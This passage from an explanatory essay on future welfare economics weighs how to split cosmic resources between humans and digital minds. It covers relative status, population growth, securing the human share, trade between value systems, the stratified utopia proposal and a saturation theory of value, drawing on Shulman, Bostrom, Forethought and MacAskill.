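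New inventions could also keep raising utility for people who only want good lives for themselves. But if their wants were fully satisfied, 0.01% of the endowment could be worth exactly as much to them as 100%.

### Rivals and descendants

People who care about their position relative to others could find the compromise better or worse than the table suggests, depending on whom they compare themselves with. If they compare themselves only with other humans, the division makes their neighbours poorer too. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three-quarters of the benefit of a higher income disappears when everyone gets richer. A tenfold rise for everyone then adds only 0.23 points on the ladder, so a present life at 6 points is worth as much as 26 tenfold increases, and the 0.01% share is worth 90% as much as everything. But if people compare themselves with digital minds, the division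 would put them near the bottom of society forever. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has, and no fixed share can guarantee that.

The human population might also grow. If N is 13 and the population becomes 100,000 times larger under either division, each person would have 100 million times today's consumption if humans kept everything, and 10,000 times if they kept 0.01%. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller share would then be worth 50% as much as the whole, compared with 69% without population growth. At 1% a year, the population would grow a billionfold in about 2,100 years, and consumption per person from the 0.01% share would fall back to today's level. On the total utilitarian view, the extra lives would themselves be valuable, but then humans too would value resources in proportion to their amount, and would lose nearly all the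 possible value by accepting 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss population growth among digital minds, but their argument also applies to humans. They expect that if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would limit births or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. Without a rule like this, no fixed endowment can keep everyone rich indefinitely.

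### Keeping the share

A share would be worth nothing to humans if they couldn't keep it. Shulman and Bostrom think keeping it would be harder than describing a good division, because digital minds could soon outnumber people and think much faster. Even principles that most people now accept could reduce the human share. If every mind got an equal basic income, the payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs, which could be too little to keep a human alive. If governments gave money to whoever would benefit most, they might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. And if every mind had a vote, digital minds could outvote humans and change the rules.

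They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will pass that wish on to the minds they design. To defend the human share, they note that most people already accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they acknowledge that even if the share is justified, this way of securing it raises a further moral question. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to support their parents' privileges, and it isn't obvious why doing the same to digital minds would be better.

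For humans, the security of their share can matter as much as its size. At an N of 13 with logarithmic utility, suppose the 0.01% share has a 70% chance of lasting and humans otherwise get nothing beyond their present consumption. Raising that chance to 90% would increase the share's expected value by 14 percentage points, almost as much as making a guaranteed share a hundred times larger.

### Trade between values

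A person can want both a comfortable life and a universe full of happy minds, and people weigh these aims differently. Forethought argues that these differences allow enormous gains from trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant human world, while a minority are total utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible everywhere. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, both groups could get almost everything they wanted.

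Suppose common-sense values can get 100 points from nearby resources and 1 point from distant ones, and the reverse is true for cosmic values. If each side gets half of each kind of resource, each scores 50.5 points. If common-sense values get all the nearby resources and cosmic values get all the distant ones, each scores 100.

This works much less well between two groups that would each find twice the resources twice as valuable. If one wants to fill the galaxies with bliss and the other with monuments, every galaxy one gains is lost to the other. They can both gain only by finding something that serves both aims at once. Forethought suggests that people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. But two groups that worship different gods may find no such compromise, even though their values look very similar to an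 outsider.

The number of people with open-ended aims therefore matters. Forethought expects, as a rough guess, that altruists are about ten times as common among these people as among people in general. If 1 in 1,000 people were altruists of the relevant kind, they would be 1 in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies. But great wealth could increase the competition, because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may pursue whichever want is hardest to satisfy. So the timing of a bargain over how to divide resources could matter too, since people might accept a small share while they are still fairly poor but demand far more once they are rich.

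Threats could undo these gains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Forethought warns that if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, or a few people could seize power before anyone has a chance to trade.

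#### Stratified utopia

A 2025 proposal called stratified utopia would use this kind of trade to divide up the universe. Ordinary human values would get the resources close to Earth in space and time, and more unusual values would get distant galaxies and the far future. The innermost layer would look like today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Successive layers further out would have people who live for centuries, people who redesign their bodies, and people who live in virtual worlds. The outermost layers might contain no humans, only minds built for maximum wellbeing or matter arranged to suit an ideal we can't yet understand.

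With logarithmic utility, humans do fairly well even under a very lopsided division of this kind. If ten billion galaxies like ours were within reach, N would be about 34. If humans got only the Milky Way, their share would be a million times smaller than 0.01%, but they would get 24/34, or 71%, of the gain from having everything.

The proposal's author estimates that it has only about a 5% chance of happening, based on multiplying the chances of four conditions: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that ordinary and unusual values have comparable influence (50%), that they want different resources (45%), and that the arrangement lasts (30%). Critics have attacked the first and third conditions in particular. A war over values might end with one side taking everything. People may also find each other's ideal worlds intolerable, as when one person sees wild nature as full of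 suffering and another sees a world managed by AI as a kind of torture.

One reply is that people who worry most about suffering in nature usually care far more about the vast resources elsewhere, so they could accept a wild Earth in exchange. This is plausible for someone who wants to minimise total suffering, but not for someone who can't accept any suffering on Earth. Distance also doesn't help with disputes over a single sacred site. Fairness is another problem, because people in the inner layers might have much worse lives than they could have further out. The proposal would let them move outwards when they die, if they would want this on reflection.

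### If total value also has a limit

So far, only the total utilitarian has always wanted more resources. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of a theory that the philosophers William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney are developing, proposes that the value of a whole world has an upper limit. The theory is motivated by the concern that monotony is bad. If the aim is only to get the most wellbeing per unit of resources, the best future probably consists of one extremely efficient mind copied as many times as possible. MacAskill thinks a world with a wide range of excellent lives would be better, even if its total wellbeing were slightly lower.

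The theory imagines a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its own place on the map and the area around it. The first few make a dark area much brighter, but when an area is already bright, another near-copy adds very little. The value of the world is the total brightness of the map. In the draft's simplified example, with nine areas, the brightness of an area is:

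brightness = x ÷ (x + 1)

Here x is the amount of wellbeing that falls on the area. An area reaches half its maximum brightness with 1 unit of wellbeing and three-quarters with 3 units. No amount of wellbeing can make an area brighter than 1, or the whole map brighter than 9.

This could make the 99.99% division better than giving everything to super-beneficiaries. Suppose there are two areas, one lit only by human experiences and the other only by digital ones, and a million units of wellbeing to divide between humans and digital minds. If digital minds get everything, the world is worth just under 1. If humans get 0.01%, or 100 units, the human area has a brightness of 0.99 and the digital area hardly dims, so the world is worth 1.99. But digital minds might be able to have all the experiences that humans have, in which case they could light up the human area without biological humans.

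In *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post that answers objections, MacAskill points out that the theory also counts against keeping everything for humans. A future with many kinds of joyful human lives but no AI or alien forms of life could still lack most kinds of good experience. The best division would then depend much more on how many kinds of good experience each group could have than on which group was more efficient.

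However, the limit might make little practical difference. In the version Forethought favours, value rises almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies. Below that scale, super-beneficiaries would still make good use of every additional galaxy, and the total utilitarian's reasoning would hardly change.

Elliott Thornley objects that choosing variety over identical excellent lives makes some particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that most people wouldn't want to repeat the best moment of their life forever, even if they never got bored, and that we should judge a world in the same way. This persuades only someone who already thinks of a world as like one long life. Other critics note that if variety matters, the value of a new happy life would depend on what exists in distant galaxies. In an infinite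 universe, there might already be so many lives of every good kind that nothing anyone did would make the world noticeably better. Forethought suggests letting extra lives break ties between such worlds by infinitely small amounts, which would preserve a reason to help people, but a strangely weak one.

Forethought considers suffering the view's most serious problem. If the badness of suffering also has a limit, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding a vast amount of similar suffering does almost no further harm. If it has no limit, a tiny chance of enough additional suffering can outweigh any utopia. People dividing up a vast endowment could avoid relying on either answer by agreeing to prevent the creation of miserable minds. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include such a rule, even if it disadvantages humans somewhat, since humanity can thrive without creating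 minds that suffer more than any human could.
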